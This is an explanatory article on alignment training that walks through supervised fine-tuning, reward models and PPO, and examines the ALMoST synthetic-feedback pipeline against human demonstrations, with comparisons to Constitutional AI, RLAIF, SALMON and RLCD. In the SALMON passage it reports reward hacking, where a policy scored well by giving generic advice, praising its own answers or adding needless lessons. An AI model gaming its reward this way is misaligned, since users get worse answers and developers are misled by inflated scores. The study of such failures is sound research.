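# Training a language model on demonstrations chosen by a synthetic reward model, then by reinforcement learning, compared with human demonstrations

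## Demonstrations, reward models and reinforcement learning in alignment training

In alignment training, developers of an AI assistant take a language model that can already write fluent text and train it further to respond as people want. This usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. In the best-known early recipe, paid contractors wrote the demonstrations. In later work, models write the responses, and a second model, trained with little or no human labelling, chooses among them. The second model's scores then serve as the reward in a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the assistant learns from its own attempts.

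### What pretraining leaves undone

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Nothing in this procedure marks a prompt as a request. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a series of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through alignment training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. When researchers asked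 GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it instead produced three more story prompts, as a page of writing exercises might.

The model does not obviously lack the ability to do what the user wanted in either case. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes alignment training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, and notes that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If that is right, a demonstration only has to show which of the model's possible responses is wanted, so its writer need not know more than the model and might not have to be a person.

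### The usual order: InstructGPT

The frog story comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human data and trained InstructGPT in three steps.

The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For one demonstration, the loss that training tries to make small is

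$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens in the written response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token the contractor wrote, given everything before it. The loss is low when the model assigns the response a high probability. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that this is the pretraining objective applied to a much smaller and better set of texts.

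A lower loss does not always mean a better assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after the first pass, but further passes improved the model's human ratings. They therefore chose the final version by its reward model score, so even this human-led method used a learned score for one choice in the supervised stage.

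That reward model was the product of the second step. For about 33,000 prompts, models wrote between four and nine responses and a contractor ranked them. Every ranking breaks down into comparisons, each made of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one; four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues then took a fine-tuned model, removed the layer that produces token probabilities, and trained it to output a single quality score $r_\phi(x,y)$ with the loss

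$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. In words, subtract the loser's score from the winner's, read the difference as the probability that a judge picks the winner, and take minus its logarithm. Equal scores mean a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the winner leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare such scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts who will win.

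A reward model's training loss depends on the label but not on whether a contractor, a rule or another model supplied it. The human labels used for InstructGPT were noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the other contractors' choices with about 70% accuracy.

Reinforcement learning came third. It used about 31,000 customer prompts without any human responses or labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and training sought to maximise

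$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, here the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from the reference. So the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times that distance. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference costs $2.3\beta$.

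Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the same objective two years earlier in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse into one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Without it, training is more prone to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

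Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) did the maximising. PPO samples a batch of responses and scores them. A second network, the value function, estimates what score to expect from the text so far. Tokens that led to a better result than expected become more probable and the rest less probable, then the cycle repeats with fresh samples. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Patel distinguishes this limit, which is relative to the policy that produced the latest samples, from the KL penalty, which is always relative to the original fine-tuned model.

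Contractors preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning ranked above GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt but below the models that had gone through reinforcement learning. Developers have since added more stages. Lambert describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

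### What a demonstration costs and what it can teach

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed contractors working on passages from novels. The contractors took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another 4 to write a summary, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. Because they could make three comparisons after one reading, each comparison took about 1.8 minutes in practice, while a demonstration took 6.5.

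In return, a demonstration carries far more information, potentially thousands of bits by the same paper's estimate, while a comparison yields less than one. Much of that information is detail the model does not need. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the SFT loss treats a made-up fact and an unusual synonym alike, as tokens that differ from the text, and that it pulls the model towards careless demonstrations as strongly as towards good ones. Demonstrations also contain no examples of what to avoid, whereas a comparison covers whole responses and includes a worse one.

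Wu and colleagues compared demonstrations and comparisons directly, using the same contractors to produce both for a model of 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation of 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat imitation of 20,000 demonstrations. Demonstrations were worth collecting early on, but comparisons became more useful once the model could already write a passable summary. This is firmer evidence than the more famous result of Stiennon and colleagues, whose contractors preferred the model's summaries to the human ones it had first learned to imitate. Those human summaries came from Reddit users, and many were poor.

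These methods rely on the idea that judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues built their method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not perform it. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback on clips one or two seconds long. In the preference-data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this difference in difficulty a core intuition for why comparison data works, and extends it to AI judges.

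*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the extension in creative writing, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. When a model chose among several of its own drafts, the chosen draft was better on average than a single draft. The gain grew with the number of drafts and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

Judging a summary is not always much faster than writing one. Wu and colleagues found that a contractor needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and a little over one more hour to summarise it, so a judge who has to read the book first saves almost no time. They split books into passages for this reason.

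Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning produces the same policy as training on the comparisons directly. In practice, the two-stage method usually works better. The explanation that held up best in their experiments is that a good reward model is often simpler to learn than a good policy, so reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. The limit on information also applies to a reward model trained without human labels, whose information about quality comes from the pretrained model it started as, or from the rule or model that labelled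 its comparisons.

### Reward model first

In InstructGPT, contractors write the demonstrations before the reward model exists, so it has no influence on them. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) reversed this order in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. Their method, ALMoST, first trains a reward model on comparisons labelled by a rule of thumb. The reward model then selects responses to use as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and later provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

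People call the data in such recipes "synthetic" without distinguishing who writes the responses from who judges them. For InstructGPT, people wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, but models wrote the responses being compared. In ALMoST, models write the responses and a synthetic reward model, trained on comparisons with little or no human labelling, judges them. Alpaca, which Kim and colleagues use as a baseline, learned from 52,000 examples that InstructGPT generated. No person wrote those responses, but InstructGPT had itself been trained using tens of thousands of human rankings. So if model-written demonstrations work well, that may be only weak evidence about whether human judgement is dispensable.

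It also matters which model generates the demonstrations. Self-generated data comes from the model in training or an earlier version of it, while distilled data comes from a different model, usually a stronger one. Kim and colleagues present ALMoST as an alternative to distillation from proprietary systems such as ChatGPT. It does avoid those systems, but its demonstrations are still distilled under this definition, because a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters generates them to train one with 7 billion. When a small model improves after such training, the cause may be the reward model's choices or the larger model's better writing. Self-generated data rules out the second explanation.

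The new order also makes training depend more on the reward model. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, selection fills the demonstrations with long answers, fine-tuning teaches the policy to write them, and reinforcement learning rewards even longer ones. The KL penalty offers less protection than it did in InstructGPT because it keeps the policy close to a reference that has already learned the bias. However, selection can only choose from what the writing model produces, and a flaw in the reward model does no harm at that stage if it never favors one candidate over another.

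The evidence needs to show whether a policy trained on demonstrations chosen by a synthetic reward model matches the quality of one trained on human demonstrations. It also needs to show whether errors grow when the same reward model first selects the demonstrations and then supplies the reward.

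## The ALMoST pipeline, step by step

Kim and colleagues built ALMoST in the spring of 2023, soon after Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of pretrained models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They compared it with the first open assistants. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and Dolly and OpenAssistant on demonstrations that people wrote. All of these systems are far weaker than current ones, so ALMoST's scores are mainly useful for comparison with others from the same months. The paper is still useful for understanding the training method, because it describes every stage and reports what happened when some parts were left out.

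### Step 1: a rule of thumb labels the comparisons

The pipeline begins with 10 queries that the team wrote by hand. They extended the list with Self-Instruct, a 2022 procedure in which a pretrained model reads a few tasks and writes another one like them. Each time, LLaMA-30B read 10 queries, seven of them fixed and three from its own earlier output, and wrote a new one. A script discarded queries that shared too much wording with earlier ones, as well as those containing words such as "image" or "video", which suggest tasks a text model cannot do. About 10,000 queries remained. Kim and colleagues later released code that starts from 100 seed queries, so anyone who runs it will get somewhat different data.

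Five versions of LLaMA, none with any alignment training, then responded to the queries. Each was given one or more example conversations between a person and an assistant, followed by the query, and continued the text in the assistant's role. The examples came from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which used fourteen conversations in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The paper calls the set the HHH prompt, for helpful, honest and harmless, although the assistant doesn't resist a harmful request in any of the conversations.

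Kim and colleagues also revised some of these conversations by hand to make the Faithful prompt. In the HHH version of one conversation, a person asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, and the assistant first asks whether they mean adding it to the cooking water. In the Faithful version, the assistant says yes, lists three reasons and adds how much salt to use. When the person asks for a recipe, the assistant gives a full one with ingredients and numbered steps.

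The team ranked the responses without having anyone read them, by assuming that responses improve with a larger model, more example conversations and better examples. These assumptions put the five versions in a fixed order. A response from a higher-ranked version counts as better than one from a lower-ranked version, regardless of content. Five responses to a query can yield up to ten comparisons.

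Some evidence for the assumptions predates ALMoST. Askell and colleagues had collected about 6,000 human comparisons between versions of their models. Among versions with the full HHH prompt, Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. They attributed this plateau to the contractors, who had little training and an incentive to finish quickly, and did not think the two largest models were equally good. A prompt with one example conversation also did slightly worse than the full prompt, which had fourteen.

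To test the ranking directly, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each version's responses with Alpaca-7B's on 80 questions assembled by Vicuna's developers. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order switched, giving 160 verdicts per version. The test also included three versions that were not among the five.

| Model size | Example conversations | Place in the ranking | Wins over Alpaca-7B | Ties | Losses |
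|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 3 Faithful | 1st | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 30B | 5 HHH | 2nd | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 13B | 3 HHH | 3rd | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 7B | 3 HHH | 4th | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 7B | 1 HHH | 5th | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| 7B | 5 HHH | not used | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| 13B | 3 Faithful | not used | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| 7B | 3 Faithful | not used | 52 | 14 | 94 |

The order broadly holds, but the three assumptions are not equally good. The number of example conversations made almost no difference. Larger models did better with either prompt. The quality of the examples mattered most. With three Faithful conversations, the 7B model won 52 times, while the 30B model with five HHH conversations won 39. If the ranking had included the 7B Faithful version, the size rule would have wrongly placed it below that 30B model, while the quality rule would have placed it above.

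This affects what the reward model can learn. Of the ten possible pairs of versions, the four that compare the Faithful prompt with the HHH prompt have the widest gap in quality. The three lowest-ranked versions are so close that labels ranking them against each other may be little better than guesses, although all three lose to Alpaca so often that comparing them with it might hide real differences. Much of the signal is therefore the Faithful prompt's style, with its direct answers and long lists of detail. People wrote three conversations in this style, so the method still uses a very small number of human demonstrations.

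Later work supports the assumption about size. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset in which an AI judge scored responses from many models, larger models were generally better than smaller ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reuses the rule almost unchanged, treating the larger model's response as the better one in all 21 pairs among seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The gap in quality between the two responses strongly predicted how well an 8B model did after training on these comparisons, so ALMoST's comparisons between neighbouring versions near the bottom of the ranking were probably its least useful.

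### Two filters for wrong labels

A rule that ignores the text will sometimes label the worse response as better, so Kim and colleagues used two filters to catch such cases. The first discards responses that begin with phrases such as "I don't know". It then keeps a comparison only if the winning response is longer than the losing one or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ is the mean length of the responses and $S$ is their standard deviation. The idea is that a very short response from a good model is often an accident of sampling.

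One of the paper's examples is the query "What is the most common language in South America?" The 30B model, prompted with five HHH conversations, replied that it did not know offhand and would do a quick web search. The filter dropped this response and every comparison that included it. The 13B model wrote one sentence naming Spanish, and the 7B model wrote only "Spanish." The filter kept the comparison between these two because the 13B model's response was both higher-ranked and longer.

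The top-ranked response contains errors that the filter does not catch. It also names Spanish, but says that 410 million people in South America and 17.7 million Brazilians speak it, for a total of about 537 million. The two numbers add up to 427.7 million, and the first is close to the population of the whole continent, about half of which speaks Portuguese. The rule still labels this response as better than the 13B model's plain sentence, and the length condition does not exclude it.

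In another example, the assistant is asked what it can say about the moon. The 13B model replied, "What would you like to know?", while the 7B model gave some facts. The rule would have labelled the 13B model's uninformative reply as better, but the length condition removed the pair.

The second filter was another reward model, trained on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers. A synthetic comparison was kept only if this model also scored the response labeled as better above the other one. After both filters, 13,687 comparisons remained.

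StackExchange votes are human judgements, but the paper's headline count of human effort excludes them. Kim and colleagues write that the framework needs only 18 human annotations, 10 seed queries and 8 example conversations, compared with about 200 for Dromedary, a similar project from the same month. But their StackExchange reward model learned from 25,057 comparisons, more than the number of synthetic comparisons. The team got the votes for free because they already existed. A team working in a language or subject without a large voting website would have to collect similar judgements or do without them.

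### How good the reward model was

Kim and colleagues trained the reward model from LLaMA-7B in one pass over the synthetic comparisons, with batches of 64 and just over 200 updates. They tested it on human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected while training an assistant, using only the helpfulness comparisons from the earliest stage of that project. The test measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that a person preferred.

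| Basis for choosing the better response | Training comparisons | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 50.0% |
| Always the longer response | none | 59.4% |
| Synthetic, without the length and keyword filter | | 55.5% |
| Synthetic, without the StackExchange filter | | 63.3% |
| StackExchange votes only | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| Synthetic, with both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
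| Human labels, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
| Human labels, full training set | 43,835 | 71.8% |

The paper describes this as 90% of the performance of the reward model with full human training, and 65.2 is about 91% of 71.8. But random guessing would score 70% by the same measure, so it makes more sense to compare gains over chance. The gain is 15.2 points with synthetic comparisons and 21.8 with human ones, so the synthetic reward model achieves about 70% of the human-trained model's gain. If the baseline is instead always choosing the longer response, it achieves a little under half of the gain.

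A better result for ALMoST is the tie at 65.2%. The synthetic comparisons contain only single queries, while HH-RLHF also has longer conversations. When the team restricted the human training data to single queries, nearly 12,000 human labels did no better than nearly 14,000 synthetic ones. At about the same size and in the same format, the rule of thumb was as useful as human judgement for this test. The table doesn't show whether more synthetic comparisons would have raised the score further, as more human data did.

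The StackExchange filter added 1.9 points. Without it, the synthetic comparisons worked about as well as the StackExchange votes alone, so combining the two sources works better than using either one. The length and keyword filter was far more important. Without it, the reward model agreed with people less often than a program that only counts characters did.

That filter may also have introduced a preference for length. Its length condition removes a comparison only if the winner is shorter than the loser, so the longer response wins more often in the comparisons that remain. Kim and colleagues argue instead that the filter keeps the reward model from developing a length bias, and cite as evidence that the model beats the always-longer rule by 5.8 points. This proves that the reward model learned something besides length, but it could still be raising the score for every extra sentence.

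### Step 2: the reward model picks the demonstrations

The next stage produces demonstrations by simulated conversation, which the paper calls reward-model-guided self-play. One prompted model plays the user. Its prompt contains the HHH conversations under a new instruction, which tells the human to be curious and to ask follow-up questions if an answer is not good enough. LLaMA-30B plays the assistant with the Faithful prompt. At each turn, it samples four responses, and only the one the reward model scores highest stays in the conversation (best-of-N selection with N = 4).

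LLaMA-7B trained on the resulting 19,752 demonstrations for three passes, using the same settings as Alpaca except for the template around the text. This training left out the Faithful prompt, so the 7B model had to learn to respond the same way without the prompt's examples.

Selecting demonstrations is harder for the reward model than ranking the comparisons in step 1. Each of those comparisons was between responses from two different versions of LLaMA, but in step 2 all four candidates come from the same model with the same prompt, so the rule of thumb would rank them equal. The reward model only helps if the features that distinguish a strong version's responses from a weak one's also distinguish good samples from bad ones from the same model.

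An ablation suggests that selection by the reward model accounts for part of the improvement. Kim and colleagues trained a second 7B model on conversations from the same self-play, but without the reward model. GPT-4 preferred it to Alpaca-7B in 40.0% of verdicts, compared with 54.3% for the model trained with selection. A third model, trained on self-play with the HHH prompt and no selection, was preferred in 15.0%. Replacing the HHH prompt therefore added 25 points, and selection by the reward model added another 14.

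Static HHH, a benchmark by Askell and colleagues, tests whether a model favours the better of two given responses. The same three models scored 67.8% with selection, 66.0% without it and 61.3% with the HHH prompt. The benchmark has only around 200 items, so the 1.8-point gain from selection amounts to about four items. The GPT-4 result is larger but also comes from a small test, with 80 questions and one trained model in each condition.

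The same 30B model wrote the responses in both conditions, so the teacher's larger size cannot explain the gain from selection. With the Faithful prompt and no selection, the teacher's own responses won 48% of verdicts against Alpaca (77 of 160). A student trained on unselected responses won a smaller share than that, and one trained on selected responses won a slightly larger share.

It is less clear what the reward model was selecting for. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help setting up an online store. Plain self-play produced "Sure, what would you like to know?", while the guided version described two e-commerce services with their features and prices. In another, the user asks whether business intelligence and analytics are the same thing. The unguided response was yes, while the guided one was no and again longer. The longer text is arguably better in both cases, but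 the paper had no condition that simply kept the longest of the four responses, so length alone could account for a good deal of the 14 points.

### Step 3: reinforcement learning with the same reward model

In the last stage, the supervised 7B model trained with PPO, and the same reward model that chose its demonstrations scored its responses. Kim and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from synthetic feedback. About 20,000 prompts came from the step 2 demonstrations, and the policy wrote 80,000 responses, about four per prompt. It trained in batches of 512 and went over each batch four times before sampling again.

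The coefficient of the KL penalty, $\beta$ in the objective from the previous section, was 0.05. If a response has become ten times as probable as it was under the supervised model, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.115 points. Under the reward model, a lead of 0.115 points corresponds to a 53% chance that a judge would pick that response. A small difference in reward can therefore offset the penalty for a large change in the policy.

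During PPO, the policy was also limited to 128 tokens per response (around 100 words), while the demonstrations were sampled with a limit of 384. Many responses must have stopped in the middle, and the reward model scored the fragments. This would have kept the policy from earning more reward with ever longer answers, whether or not that was the purpose.

Other teams could not easily check the reinforcement learning stage. Kim and colleagues released code for the synthetic comparisons, the reward model and supervised fine-tuning, but for reinforcement learning there is only a note that code will be added later. The released examples also use Llama 2, and the learning rate for the reward model differs from the one in the paper.

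### How ALMoST did against other assistants

The human evaluation used the same 80 questions from Vicuna's developers. Four tests compared the final ALMoST model with Alpaca, Dolly-v2, Vicuna and ALMoST's own supervised version. In each test, three paid workers judged the responses to every question, giving 240 verdicts. They were told to judge content and not style, and they could call a tie. The evaluation cost about $420.

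ALMoST won 55.0% of the verdicts against Alpaca and lost at most 45%, since the workers could also choose a tie. Kim and colleagues report a win rate of 58.5% against Dolly-v2 in their abstract and a different number in the body of the paper. The abstract's figure cannot be exact, because 140 wins out of 240 would be 58.3% and 141 would be 58.8%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

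The workers did not agree especially well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.41 over the four tests. It was highest, at 0.61, for Dolly-v2, ALMoST's weakest opponent. It was only 0.34 for Alpaca and 0.27 for Vicuna, whose 7B versions started from the same LLaMA model as ALMoST.

GPT-4 judged the same kind of contest and gave mostly the same results, though it declared fewer ties and rated Vicuna higher. By its judgments, the 7B ALMoST model beat Alpaca-13B, the 12B versions of OpenAssistant and Dolly-v2, and ALMoST's own supervised version, but lost to Vicuna and ChatGPT. Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so in 2023 copying a strong proprietary assistant still worked better than ALMoST's method, which did without one.

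Kim and colleagues also report that ALMoST outperformed open models trained on InstructGPT's output or on human demonstrations on alignment benchmarks, including Static HHH and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of alignment training. Askell and colleagues did not try to separate alignment from general ability when they wrote Static HHH, and they found that larger models did somewhat better on it even without an alignment prompt. They also found that putting a few TruthfulQA questions in the prompt raised TruthfulQA scores considerably, which they took as a sign that the benchmark is not a difficult alignment problem. An assistant built on a better pretrained model may therefore score higher on both benchmarks for reasons that have little to do with its demonstrations.

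ALMoST training lowered LLaMA-7B's scores on tests of general ability. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and where guessing gives about 25%, LLaMA-7B scored 31.3%, the supervised ALMoST model 31.5%, and the final model 28.9%. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts a missing word in a passage, the scores were 72.1%, 68.0% and 65.4%. Reinforcement learning caused the whole decline on MMLU, while supervised fine-tuning caused most of the decline on LAMBADA.

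The paper treats these losses as an alignment tax, in which a model gives up other abilities in exchange for better behaviour, and cites earlier findings that this often happens to models below 10 billion parameters. But Alpaca has the same size and base model, and its MMLU score rose to 40.3%, although it scored even lower than ALMoST on LAMBADA, at 64.1%. So a small model can become an assistant without losing on MMLU. The judges who preferred ALMoST to Alpaca would not have noticed a difference of this kind, because they were comparing answers to 80 open questions, many of them requests for advice.

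### Human demonstrations on a weaker base model

ALMoST's wins over Dolly and OpenAssistant don't clearly show that its demonstrations can replace human ones, because its base model could also be the reason for the wins. ALMoST started from LLaMA-7B, which was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. Dolly and OpenAssistant started from Pythia, an older family of models whose 6.9B version was pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

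In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained several pretrained models on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written demonstrations to measure how much the base model matters. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT line. Changing only the base model, from Pythia to LLaMA-7B, raised the win rate from 23.5% to 48.6%.

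They also kept LLaMA-7B fixed and changed the demonstrations. Dolly's human-written data gave a win rate of 11.0%, Alpaca's data 21.4% and OpenAssistant's human-written data 51.4%. Dolly's demonstrations therefore seem to be weak on any base model, and ALMoST would probably have beaten them without the advantage of LLaMA. ALMoST might not have beaten OpenAssistant's demonstrations on the same base model, since they beat Alpaca's by 30 points and ALMoST's lead over Alpaca was modest. The order was the same on TruthfulQA, where the model trained on OpenAssistant's data gave truthful and informative answers 40.9% of the time, against 33.5% for Alpaca's and 30.1% for Dolly's.

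In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar result on the same 80 questions used to evaluate ALMoST. They trained LLaMA-7B on OpenAssistant conversations, keeping only the top-ranked response at each turn. This resembles ALMoST's second step, but with responses written by people. GPT-4 gave the model 87.0% of the score it gave ChatGPT, and gave a LLaMA-7B model trained on Alpaca's data 64.4%, with a margin of about 5 points on each. ALMoST was never compared with a model like this one. The OpenAssistant model it outperformed was built on Pythia instead of LLaMA, so that result is weak evidence against human demonstrations.

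Differences in response length complicate the comparison. OpenAssistant's responses average about 210 tokens, Dolly's about 90 and Alpaca's about 65. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and the number of different tokens in its responses. ALMoST also gives long answers. When asked how to improve one's time management, it wrote more than 200 words even in the paper's shortened version, while Alpaca wrote 51. A preference for fuller answers may explain some of ALMoST's lead over Alpaca, and some of OpenAssistant's.

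Human judges can reveal what such a preference doesn't show, depending on what they are asked. In Wang and colleagues' study, a 7B model trained on their mixed data did better in GPT-4's pairwise comparisons than a 65B model trained only on human-written data. But the 65B model did better when people judged whether each response was acceptable on its own, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. ALMoST's workers only chose between pairs. They could record a tie as both good or both bad, but the results combined the two into one category.

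## Other ways to train a reward model with little or no human labelling

In ALMoST, the label on a comparison depends only on which model wrote each response. Most other methods have a language model read both responses and pick one. They then train the reward model in much the same way as InstructGPT's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with a model's estimate of that probability.

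The number of new human labels is a poor measure of how much human judgement such a method uses. People may have written its prompts, principles or seed examples. The judge may also have been trained on human feedback before the project began, in which case its labels reflect that feedback.

### A model as the judge

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels for one quality, harmlessness. As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI*, an assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A second model read the conversation, the two responses as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles drawn at random. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability $p$ that the judge gives to option A, and the loss becomes

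$$L = -\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so a label of 0.55 asks for a gap of only 0.2 points, while a label of 1 always favours a wider gap. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it committed to one answer and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the labels between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the target gap to about 0.4 points.

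This method still uses a lot of human input. The same reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and people wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning were responses that an assistant had criticised and rewritten according to the principles. Both that assistant and the judge that wrote out its reasoning had already been trained by reinforcement learning on human helpfulness labels.

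Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. This result partly reflects new instructions to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones. The workers who provided the older labels didn't have that instruction and had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the models became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

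Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) more directly with learning from human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing pairs of responses and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. On summarisation, people preferred the policy trained with AI labels to the supervised model 71% of the time, and the policy trained with human labels 73% of the time. The two policies tied when compared with each other. Results for helpful dialogue were similar. When the policies were given harmful prompts, 88% of responses were harmless with AI labels, against 76% with human labels.

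This is good evidence for AI labels because PaLM 2 had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. People still supplied the prompts, the rating instructions, and the summaries that the policy first learned to imitate.

Such judges often show position bias, favouring a response because it comes first or second. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Smaller models were more biased and agreed with people less often. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0% of the time, a smaller one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The paper compares the 78% with the 73–77% of the time that people agree with each other, but the 78% comes only from pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, which makes the test easier.

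In both projects, the finished reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains one that also takes principles. The policy first judges pairs of its own responses separately on each principle. Each training example for the reward model then includes a random selection of principles, some of them reversed to favour bad behaviour, and its label follows the principle on which the two responses differ most. Developers can therefore change what the reward model favours by changing the principles in its input.

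During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to score well without answering better. It gave general advice instead of a solution, praised its own answer, or added unnecessary lessons after solving a problem. Sun and colleagues had to write a new principle against each habit, which worked without retraining the reward model. But someone has to read the outputs to notice each habit, and a count of labels doesn't include that work.

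SALMON's 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.88 for Llama 2-Chat of the same size. The SALMON model had scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its lead came from that stage. The paper's main table lists six human demonstrations and no human preference labels, but the reward model was first pretrained on 160,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF and another 160,000 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which the paper calls synthetic.

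### Pairs that come with a label

Getting a model to write a good response and a bad one can be easier than getting it to tell them apart. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives one model two versions of the same prompt, which typically differ only in that the first calls for a harmless response and the second for a harmful one. The response to the first version automatically counts as better.

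This resembles ALMoST, which contrasts responses from models of different sizes and with different prompts. ALMoST's prompts also differed in style, but Yang and colleagues deliberately kept their two prompts similar so that the responses would differ in little except the intended quality.

No step checks whether the response to the good prompt is better. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that a model may misunderstand the instruction or produce an unlucky sample. Its method therefore uses the two prompts to score the responses as well as to generate them.

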